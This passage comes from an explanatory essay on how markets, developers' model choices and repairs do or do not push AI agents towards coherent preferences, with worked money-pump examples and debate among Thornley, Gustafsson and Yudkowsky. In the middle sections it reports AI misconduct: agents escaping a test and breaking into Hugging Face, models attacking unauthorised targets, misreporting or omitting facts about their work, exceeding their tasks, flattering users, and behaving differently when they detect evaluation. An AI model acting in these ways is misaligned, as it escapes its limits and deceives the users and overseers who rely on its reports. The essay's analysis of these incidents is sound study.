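where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also what the dividends are worth. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so high forecasts come close to proving themselves right. An agent earned up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if its error was more than about 7.

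Some models settled on 60, and others created bubbles like those in human experiments. In mixed markets, the same set of models could stay near 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. This sometimes happened when only a minority of the agents came from models that create bubbles on their own. Advanced models that normally forecast the fundamental value switched to following the trend when other agents did.

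The formula shows why that earns more points. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 200. If the sixth keeps forecasting 60, the price settles at about 171 and the sixth agent earns nothing. If it forecasts 192, the price is also 192 and the agent earns the full 1,300 points. A consistent agent that wants points should therefore forecast the inflated price. Good forecasters don't necessarily pull the price back towards what the asset is worth, and Saxena and colleagues found that such adaptation could make prices more volatile.

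Saxena and colleagues write that advanced models exploited less sophisticated ones and earned more. But the experimenters rewarded each agent for its own accuracy, so no agent's points came from another agent. One agent could hurt another only by making prices harder to predict, which is very different from a money pump. Neither experiment tested whether losing agents disappear, because each kept the same agents until the end.

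### Whose wealth disappears

Market selection acts on whoever owns the money being traded. A person who bets their own money has to stop when it runs out. A deployed agent usually trades with its owner's money, so if it empties the account, the owner can add more and keep running the same model. Other owners may be running thousands of copies of that model, and those copies are unaffected by the loss.

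As in Claudius's shop, a model that loses money stays in use unless someone notices the loss and chooses another model. Luck makes bad trading hard to recognise. In the coin example, Ben, the inaccurate trader, is certain to lose in the long run, but he still has about 45% of the money after ten typical tosses. An owner who checked the account then could easily blame chance for the loss. An owner who judged trading agents by one good year might replace a careful model with one that underestimates risk.

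Wealth can also move between owners. If people who use accurate agents grow richer than people who use inaccurate ones, accurate agents will manage more of the market's money, even if nobody retrains or replaces a model. But the owner also decides how much to save and may limit risk, so the same model could keep one account solvent and bankrupt another.

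## Developers and customers who choose between models

An owner who notices that a trading agent is losing money can switch to another model. Developers also compare finished models, both before and after release, then keep one and drop the others. Unlike gradient descent, this selection doesn't change any model's parameters.

The simplest choice is between checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training. A developer scores several and keeps the best, as Dragonevskiy did in his later experiments. Companies also choose between larger changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small adjustments to ChatGPT's training separately, combines them into one updated model, and evaluates that model for launch.

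| Choice | What the chooser measures | Who decides | How the decision reaches the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a checkpoint | Scores on test questions | The developer's researchers | Later training starts from the copy they keep |
| Passing a release test | Ability, safety and behaviour | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | A rejected model goes back for more work |
| Comparing versions on live users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | The developer, guided by users | The preferred version replaces the old one |
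| Setting a price | Running costs and demand | The developer | High costs are a reason to build a thriftier model |
| Retiring a model | Usage, cost and risk | The developer | Customers move to a model that remains |
| Switching | Results, bills and convenience | The customer | Lost sales and complaints influence what the developer builds |

A newer model doesn't always replace an older one completely. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, Anthropic passes some cybersecurity requests from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, and some biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic probably uses the older models for these requests because they are less capable of doing harm.

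How far these choices favour coherence depends on how closely coherence goes with what the chooser measures. Suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of n candidates, and that scores and coherence follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. On average, the winner's coherence exceeds the average candidate's by

ρ × mₙ standard deviations

where mₙ is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.85 for three candidates and 1.54 for ten. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.1, the gain is only 0.15 standard deviations. If the correlation is negative, the choice makes the model less coherent.

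The correlation may be high for forecasts, since Andrews and Sarkar found that more consistent models forecast better. It may be low for preferences, since Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with size. But both studies compared finished models, which differ far more than two checkpoints from the same training run do.

### Three candidates

Suppose a developer is choosing among three models for office work and gives each the same tasks in two wordings. The consistency column shows how often both wordings led to the same result, whether success or failure. The last column shows how often the model did something it had no permission to do.

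| Candidate | Success rate | Cost per task | Consistency | Exceeded its authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $2.00 | 84% | 6% |
| B | 84% | $0.40 | 80% | 4% |
| C | 86% | $1.00 | 96% | 1% |

The winner depends on the developer's rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 90% | 84% | 86% | A |
| Successes per dollar | 0.45 | 2.10 | 0.86 | B |
| Success, provided it exceeds its authority on no more than 2% of tasks | Fails | Fails | 86% | C |
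| Success with both wordings | 82% | 74% | 84% | C |

The first three rules don't use consistency. C is the most consistent candidate, but it wins under the safety bar because the other two fail it. If A and C swapped consistency figures, the winners under the first three rules would stay the same.

The last rule does count consistency. If s is the success rate and a is the consistency, only one wording succeeds on a share 1 − a of the tasks, so both succeed on

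s − (1 − a)/2

For A, this is 90% − 8% = 82%. With C's consistency it would be 88%, and A would win.

Successes per dollar is a crude rule, because a model that succeeded once in ten attempts, at a cent per attempt, would score 10 and beat all three. A customer who gains V dollars from each success would do better to compare Vs − c, where s is the success rate and c is the cost per task. A then beats B only if 0.06 × V exceeds $1.60, so B is better for a customer who gains $10 from a success, and A is better for one who gains $100. C is never the best choice, because it beats B only when V is above $30 and beats A only when V is below $25.

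### What users liked in April 2025

OpenAI used its customers' reactions twice when preparing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. First, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Then it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and judging by their ratings, preferences and usage, they seemed to like it.

OpenAI's standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. OpenAI launched the update because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

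The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked useful alone but together produced flattery. It thought they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on the company's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

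Comparisons of this kind can even favour a model that contradicts itself. Suppose half of the users believe a claim and half deny it, and that 90% of users approve of an answer that agrees with them while 50% approve of one that disagrees. A model that gives everyone the same answer gets 70% approval, while one that agrees with everyone gets 90% and wins the comparison. Each user sees only one of the contradictory answers, and the developer would see only the higher ratings, though a bettor could make a Dutch book against the model by asking for its probabilities once as a believer and once as a denier.

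After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before release and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.

### A model that finished more and obeyed less

OpenAI applied a safety bar of this kind in September 2026. That July, its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then based a new test on the incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model does anything it isn't allowed to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked something other than its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, and OpenAI used this result to advertise the new model.

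On 28 September, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not name.

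Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. If models were compared only on task success, GPT-6.1 Astra might have won, like candidate A. Someone choosing between models has to accept or reject each model's good and bad habits together, whereas a developer training a model can at least try to change one and keep the other.

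OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to continue refining it for later versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

The new model still had a related fault. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card, its report on testing the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Jain had cited the way GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work as one reason for shelving that model. This time OpenAI released the model and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), said it was investigating the omissions. So a model can do worse on one measure of honesty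 and still be released. The omissions may have been less serious than GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, or OpenAI may have given more weight to other results.

Release tests are also less informative when a model can recognise them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 often seems to recognise when it is being evaluated. People who choose the model with the best test results may therefore pick one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

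### Nearly the same work for less money

When several models can do a job, developers and customers may choose between them on price. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that business customers were increasingly worried about the cost of AI when Anthropic released the model in July 2026. Opus 5 let them choose how much effort it put into a task. Journal du Net's *Anthropic dégaine Opus 5.5* reports that users had also complained about the resources the most powerful models consumed, which left little everyday use even on expensive plans. OpenAI's rival programming tool, Codex, had allowed more use.

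Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the model matches Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a higher tier, on most work and costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens, and most come from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Cached input is text that the model has already processed and reuses.

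| | New input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |

The saving comes from lower prices and from the model using fewer tokens. If every price had fallen by 20%, a 40% saving would mean that the model used 25% fewer tokens, because 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The price of cached input fell by 60%, so the true reduction in tokens is probably smaller. Only that reduction reflects a change in how the agent works.

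GPT-6.2 Astra had a larger change of this kind, if OpenAI's figures are right. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, it scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI had cut its prices by 20%, and by 60% for cached input. Even if all the text had been cached, the cost would have been 40% of its old level, so the model must also have used fewer tokens. Infobae notes that these were the company's own tests.

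Prices per token can mislead customers about the cost of a task. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, although the two had the same token prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, but each task cost only 75% more. Astra scored no higher on the company's general index than the model it replaced, so a customer who judged by that index would have had no reason to pay more.

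Some testers now publish costs with their scores. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, sets AI systems unfamiliar puzzles and games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden tasks at $0.20 per task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task and states that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". The costs are based on retail prices, so a developer can improve a model's position by cutting its price. ARC Prize's rules limit each run to $10,000, but R&D World puts GPT-6 Astra's two runs at $26,098 and $18,817.

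ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the cost of computing from a second measure of waste, the number of actions an agent takes in a game. An agent that made three useless moves and returned to where it started would do worse on this second measure even if its tokens were free. This resembles the penalty for a useless loop in training, but here the worse result affects a published comparison and changes the agent only if a developer responds.

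Cost competition leaves more than one model in use. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5% of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI sells both because only some customers will pay more for a small improvement.

### Does anyone choose for coherence?

Published accounts of release tests suggest that developers look mainly for specific kinds of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, and inventing facts. Its headings on safety, alignment and monitoring don't mention tests for cyclic preferences or Dutch books. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic measured how well the model followed the company's written principles, how it resisted misuse, and whether it took risks on its own initiative. Anthropic also checked for sycophancy and overly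 discouraging "wet blanket" replies.

Developers value consistency in a looser sense. Anthropic praises the consistency of Opus 4.8 on long tasks, and OpenAI named consistency among the qualities that hands-on testing should check. Both seem to mean steady, reliable work. A customer would notice if a model solved a problem worded one way but failed when it was worded another way, but might never learn that the model had circular preferences among suppliers. Testers can miss even unreliable performance. ARC Prize runs each model only once, so its scores don't show how much a model's results vary.

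Developers consider more than the failures that customers notice when they choose between models. They also test for dangers that most customers will never meet, such as help with biological weapons. Outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Some of these tests may favour coherence indirectly. For example, a sycophancy test that asks a model the same question as if from people with opposite opinions would catch a model that agrees with everyone. Developers may also run coherence tests that they don't publish, but none of the releases or withdrawals documented here was decided by one.

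### What a chooser can reward

Developers and customers have reasons to prefer one coherent agent to another, unlike a bookie, who can't make a guaranteed profit from any of them. They can reward obedience, and Anthropic advertises that Opus 5.5 "stays in scope". They can reward caution, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-6.2's refusals stricter and accepted that this left the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks. Or they can reward charm, as the users who approved of the April 2025 update did.

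These preferences create outcome pressure, and competition on price adds resource pressure. The two can conflict because an agent that asks for permission or checks its report may use more tokens than one that doesn't.

Those who choose between models can also be inconsistent. Users' majority preferences can form a cycle, so that most prefer version 1 of a model to version 2, most prefer 2 to 3, and most prefer 3 to 1. A developer who always released the winner of the latest comparison could replace version 1 with 3, then 3 with 2, then 2 with 1. The developer would have paid for three launches and be back with the first model, even if each version's own preferences were coherent.

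## How an exploited system gets repaired

A developer can replace a losing model without knowing why it lost, but repairing the model requires deciding what to change. Several quite different changes would stop the same loss, and most of them leave the agent's preferences as they were.

### Six repairs of one agent

The agent in the earlier example prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A and 100p, and a trader keeps offering it the next item in the cycle for a penny. The table shows what it ends up with after each of six repairs.

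| Repair | Agent ends with | Does the loss stop? | Consistent ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder its preferences, putting A above C | A and 100p | Yes | Yes |
| Remember past choices, and take nothing worse than an option it turned down | C and 99p | Here, but not in every sequence | No |
| Refuse any swap it has made before | A and 97p | After one round | No |
| Add an outside checker that blocks a return to the same item with less money | B and 98p | After two trades | No |
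| Cap its spending at 10p | C and 90p | When the 10p has gone | No |
| Average its answers | Depends on the cause of the cycle | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Reordering is the only repair that always stops the loss and leaves a consistent ranking. Reversing any one of the three preferences is enough. Putting A above C gives the order A, B, C; putting B above A gives B, C, A; and putting C above B gives C, A, B. An agent with either of the last two orders may still pay to swap A for something it prefers, but none of the three will pay for a full cycle of swaps. The trader's past winnings therefore don't show which order is right. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson counts this repair as support for his side, because an agent that has to change its preferences to escape exploitation had something wrong with them.

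Training can install a consistent rule of choice, at least in a narrow area. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an open-source model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, then recovering both levels precisely from its choices on menus it had never seen in training. This result covers only choices the model makes directly, before any reasoning.

Thornley proposed the memory rule for agents without cyclic preferences. When the agent swaps A for C, it turns down A and 100p. B and 98p would be worse than that, so it refuses the next trade and keeps C. But the outcome depends on the order of the offers. If the trader offers B first, the agent refuses, and the rule then stops it from taking C, which it likes less than B. It has now turned down C as well, and it prefers C to the A it still holds. If the trader offers B again, the rule forbids keeping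 A but allows B, so the agent pays a penny for an item it likes less than A.

An agent that refuses to repeat swaps still loses 3p for every cycle in its preferences, and the trader can move on to new items. Refusing repeated swaps also doesn't protect the agent from a trader who charges once, in advance, for leaving it alone. Gustafsson shows that if the threatened series of offers is long enough, an agent with cyclic preferences and foresight will pay more than $1,000,000 in that single payment.

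The outside checker in the table compares items and money but not preferences, so it blocks only the third trade. This leaves the agent with B and 98p, which it likes less than what it had at the start. A checker that also took into account the agent's preference for A over B could block the second trade. Like the new rules in Project Vend, both checkers leave the model unchanged, so the pump works again as soon as someone removes the checker. A spending cap also leaves the model unchanged, and if the 10p allowance renews every day, the loss recurs every day.

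Averaging works when the cycle comes from random errors. Suppose the agent ranks A, B and C in that order but gives the wrong answer to any comparison with probability e. Its three answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 16% if e is 0.2. If it answers each question five times and takes the majority answer, e falls to about 0.06 and the chance of a cycle falls to just over 5%.

If the cycle comes from a mixture of consistent rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, averaging repeated answers to each comparison can make it worse. Suppose an agent draws equally often on the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. One answer per pair produces a cycle a third of the time, but majorities over many answers almost always produce one. Chawla and colleagues trace this problem to Ramon Llull, who noticed it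 in church elections in the thirteenth century. Averaging each item's position in the rankings avoids it, because all three items average second place, so the agent is indifferent between them and won't pay to swap.

### Incomplete preferences without losses

Thornley's rule belongs to a broader argument against the idea that losses push agents towards expected utility maximisation. Writers on AI safety often appeal to "coherence theorems", by which an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none with this content:

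- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms about preferences with expected utility. They contain nothing about dominated strategies.
- Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.
- The Complete Class Theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

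That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems and need assumptions of their own. Thornley focuses on completeness. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, it will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But an agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences and cannot be an expected utility maximiser.

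The money pump starts with such an agent holding A, which it prefers to A − 1p (the same item with a penny less). It has no preference between A and B, or between A − 1p and B.

| Offer 1: B in exchange for A | Offer 2: A − 1p in exchange for B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Doesn't arise | A |
| Accepts | Refuses | B |
| Accepts | Accepts | A − 1p |

The strategy in the last row is dominated, since the agent could have kept A. The agent's preferences allow each step towards that outcome but don't require either. So the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A − 1p and keeps B. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it had none between B and A − 1p.

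Thornley argues that this holds in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. If the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z, preferring Y, the policy could force it to take Z only if Y were worse than X. Z would then be worse than X too, because it is worse than Y. But an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than X would have taken X. So the policy never forces the agent to choose against its preferences, and the agent can have any number of gaps without pursuing a dominated strategy.

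### Objections to the rule

Yudkowsky offered a counterexample in the comments. He would charge an agent pennies to go around any circle in its preferences. Where the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, and he didn't expect the agent to object. He claimed that this, together with the Complete Class Theorem, made at least one coherence theorem.

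Thornley answered that charging pennies rules out only circular preferences, and that transitivity requires more than avoiding circles. He also denied that an agent with no preference between two options has to accept every swap. Yudkowsky's circle above is complete only if the agent trades B for A − 1p, which it refuses to do under the policy. Since its preferences are incomplete, the Complete Class Theorem doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky compared such an agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing, and asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Thornley replied that the agent in the example with A, A − 1p and B can be as powerful as one likes. Another commenter thought this agent was barely different from an expected utility maximiser. Thornley agreed for an agent with a single gap in its preferences, but said that one with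 many gaps may behave quite differently.

Gustafsson raises a deeper objection. He agrees that the simple pump fails, because a cautious agent would refuse the first swap, which might lead to A − 1p and can't lead to anything better than A. But he designs another pump that exploits this caution. The agent holds A and receives offers until it accepts one or has refused four.

| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
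|---|---|---|
| 1 | A − 1p | Offer 2 |
| 2 | A − 2p | Offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Offer 4 |
| 4 | B − 1p | Keeps A |

At offer 4, the agent might accept or refuse. At offer 3, caution favours B, because refusing might leave the agent with B − 1p and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. At offer 2, it might again accept or refuse, because it has no preference between A − 2p and B. At offer 1, refusing might therefore lead to A − 2p and can't lead to anything it prefers to A − 1p. The agent therefore pays a penny for A, which it would have had for free if it had refused all four offers.

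Thornley's policy also blocks this pump. An agent that has refused A − 1p won't take A − 2p, and one that has refused B won't take B − 1p. Gustafsson considers a similar policy, sticking to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, and concludes that rationality doesn't require an agent to follow it. By offer 4, B is no longer available, and having refused it is a sunk cost. If the agent has no preference between A and B − 1p, taking B − 1p then can't be irrational.

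This may show that a rational agent is free to break the policy, but it doesn't show that an AI would break it, which is what matters for a forecast. An AI that keeps the policy avoids the loss without acting against its preferences, so this exploiter earns nothing from it. Gustafsson's objection is stronger against agents with cyclic preferences, which can escape exploitation only by acting against a preference. In the first table, for example, the agent that remembers its choices turns down B although it prefers B to C.

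Foresight is a more practical worry, because deployed agents rarely know what offers are coming. An agent does not need foresight when every offer is a swap it can decline. If it never holds anything worse than an option it turned down, it can always accept an item it prefers to its current one without breaking the policy, because any rejected option better than the new item would, by transitivity, also be better than the current one. But the agent can run into trouble if options disappear. If it gave up A for B and then lost B, it might have to choose between A − 1p and A − 2p, and the policy forbids both.

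An agent can also be exploited when its strict preferences are not transitive. One commenter described an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, it picks C, then pays a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. If it had known these trades were coming, it would have chosen A at the start. Thornley conceded that such foresight may be too much to assume of advanced AI, and that this money pump seems to work without it. He allowed that there may be reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive strict preferences, though it could still have preferential gaps.

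The policy also works only if the agent remembers its past choices. A language model that starts each session without a record of the last one could swap A for B in one session and B for A − 1p in the next.

### Passing up a certain gain

An agent may still do worse than it could even if nobody can pump resources out of it. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and Nate Soares argued about this in a conversation that Soares later wrote up. Wentworth calls a system weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also never passes up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers a system one pepper for a mushroom, and then two mushrooms for a pepper. Accepting both trades would leave it with an extra mushroom. A system that refuses both loses nothing it already had, but it misses that gain.

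Wentworth's example is a market in which Alice and Bob must both agree to any trade.

| Offer | Alice | Bob | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 pepper | +2 mushrooms | Alice refuses |
| 2 | +3 peppers | −2 mushrooms | Bob refuses |
| Both together | +2 peppers | No change | The market misses the gain |

Nobody can pump this market, because each owner blocks any trade that makes them worse off. But the market doesn't pursue a single goal. Alice would still refuse the first offer if Bob got three mushrooms from it, and if the exchange had already happened, Bob would refuse to reverse it. The market therefore has a preferential gap between the two situations. Ranking them would take a rate at which Bob's mushrooms make up for Alice's peppers, and requiring both to agree doesn't set one. The market's choices also depend on who owns what. With its price at three peppers to a mushroom in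 both cases, it accepts 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms when Alice owns nearly everything and refuses when Bob does.

Soares grants that a system can avoid money pumps without having a utility function, but he expects very capable systems to be strongly efficient too. If Alice and Bob were clever enough, they would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper ahead. To do this, they need a side deal and some shared idea of a fair split, and their utility functions alone don't determine what is fair. Wentworth doubts that most real systems make such deals, and cites organs of the body that draw on the same supply of energy. Soares accepts this as a description of many existing systems, which he says are even worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps.

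The distinction matters for repairs because a trader earns nothing from an offer that the agent refuses, so he can push the agent as far as weak efficiency but no further. A missed gain counts against the agent only if something measures the result, such as a training reward, a rival that takes the gain instead, or a developer comparing two models. A model that ended with an extra mushroom would then score higher than one that refused both offers.

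### Showing models their own cycles

An AI that could see its own cycles might remove them before anyone exploited them. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now several generations old, on the deck-building card game Dominion. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, a model chose one card from every pair, given a particular point in the game. The researchers then showed the model a cycle in its answers and asked whether to remove it. They worded the question three ways, and each wording had one version about keeping the cycle and one about removing it.

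GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike that model, chose to remove them every time under all six prompts. The cycles are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the game, since both models nearly always picked the better card when one was strictly better than the other. But the models only stated a choice. Nobody changed their preferences or checked whether new answers would have been free of cycles. Two models from one company also can't establish a trend. Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary and say that more capable models may be approaching stable preferences that still let people correct them, or may be on the way to resisting correction.

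There seems to be no published repeat of this test on current models. Related work suggests that newer models are still inconsistent, even if they remain willing to remove a cycle. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 queries to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In its example, a model recommends pursuing a sales lead with an 80% chance of $300 over one with a 20% chance of $1,400, then puts a higher price on the second lead in another session. (The post calls their expected values equal, but they are $240 and $280.) If a model would buy or sell the safe lead at $230 and the risky one at $270, a trader could sell it the risky lead, swap that for the safe one, which the model prefers, and buy the safe one back, leaving the model with a $40 loss.

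More reasoning helps, as it did in the tests by Ajayi and colleagues. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that language models widely violate the axioms of expected utility theory but do so less when they use more reasoning tokens. A length penalty in training could work against this repair by discouraging longer reasoning.

A model's statements about changing itself may also reveal little about what it would do. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) found that training simple self-descriptions into a model changed which modifications it said it would accept. Some versions rejected changes more often than the original model did, even though the descriptions could be free of any goals. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* gives models incoherent identities and tests their stated desire to switch to others. Its title suggests that incoherence need not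 make a model want to change, though an identity is not the same as a set of preferences.

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly revised themselves over 54 runs. When a model stopped depended mainly on which model it was, not on what it was trying to improve. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model from the first revision, and in some cases survived more than 100 changes. These results fit Grace's expectation that reform leaves an agent close to where it started, though the experiments studied values rather than cycles.

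### When patches are not enough

Grace's force towards coherence can still operate when easier repairs exist, if those repairs eventually take more work than a consistent ranking. Each patch covers only particular trades. Ten items contain 120 sets of three that could form a circle of preferences, and 100 items contain 161,700, but one ranking of all the items removes every circle. A price rule and a spending cap can be enough for an agent that sells snacks. An agent that buys, plans and negotiates across many fields will keep meeting trades that nobody anticipated, so a ranking may be the easier repair for it.

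The repair must also change how the agent itself chooses, which a cap or a checker doesn't do. Whoever makes the repair has to see the conflicting choices together, since an agent or developer who looks at one session at a time won't find a cycle spread across three. Something must penalise missed gains as well as bad trades. If only bad trades count, an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences and a good memory can already avoid the penalty, so it has no reason to complete its preferences.

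A spending cap limits the damage from an unpredictable agent but doesn't make the agent predictable, which developers may want for reasons unrelated to losses. Ajayi and colleagues argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one situation don't help predict its choices in another, and they suggest using their consistency test as a training reward.

Thornley accepts part of the case for coherence. When a commenter suggested that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, will probably get something close to an expected utility maximiser, he replied that this could well be right. But he disputes that money pumps would later turn a powerful agent that starts out with incomplete preferences into an expected utility maximiser.
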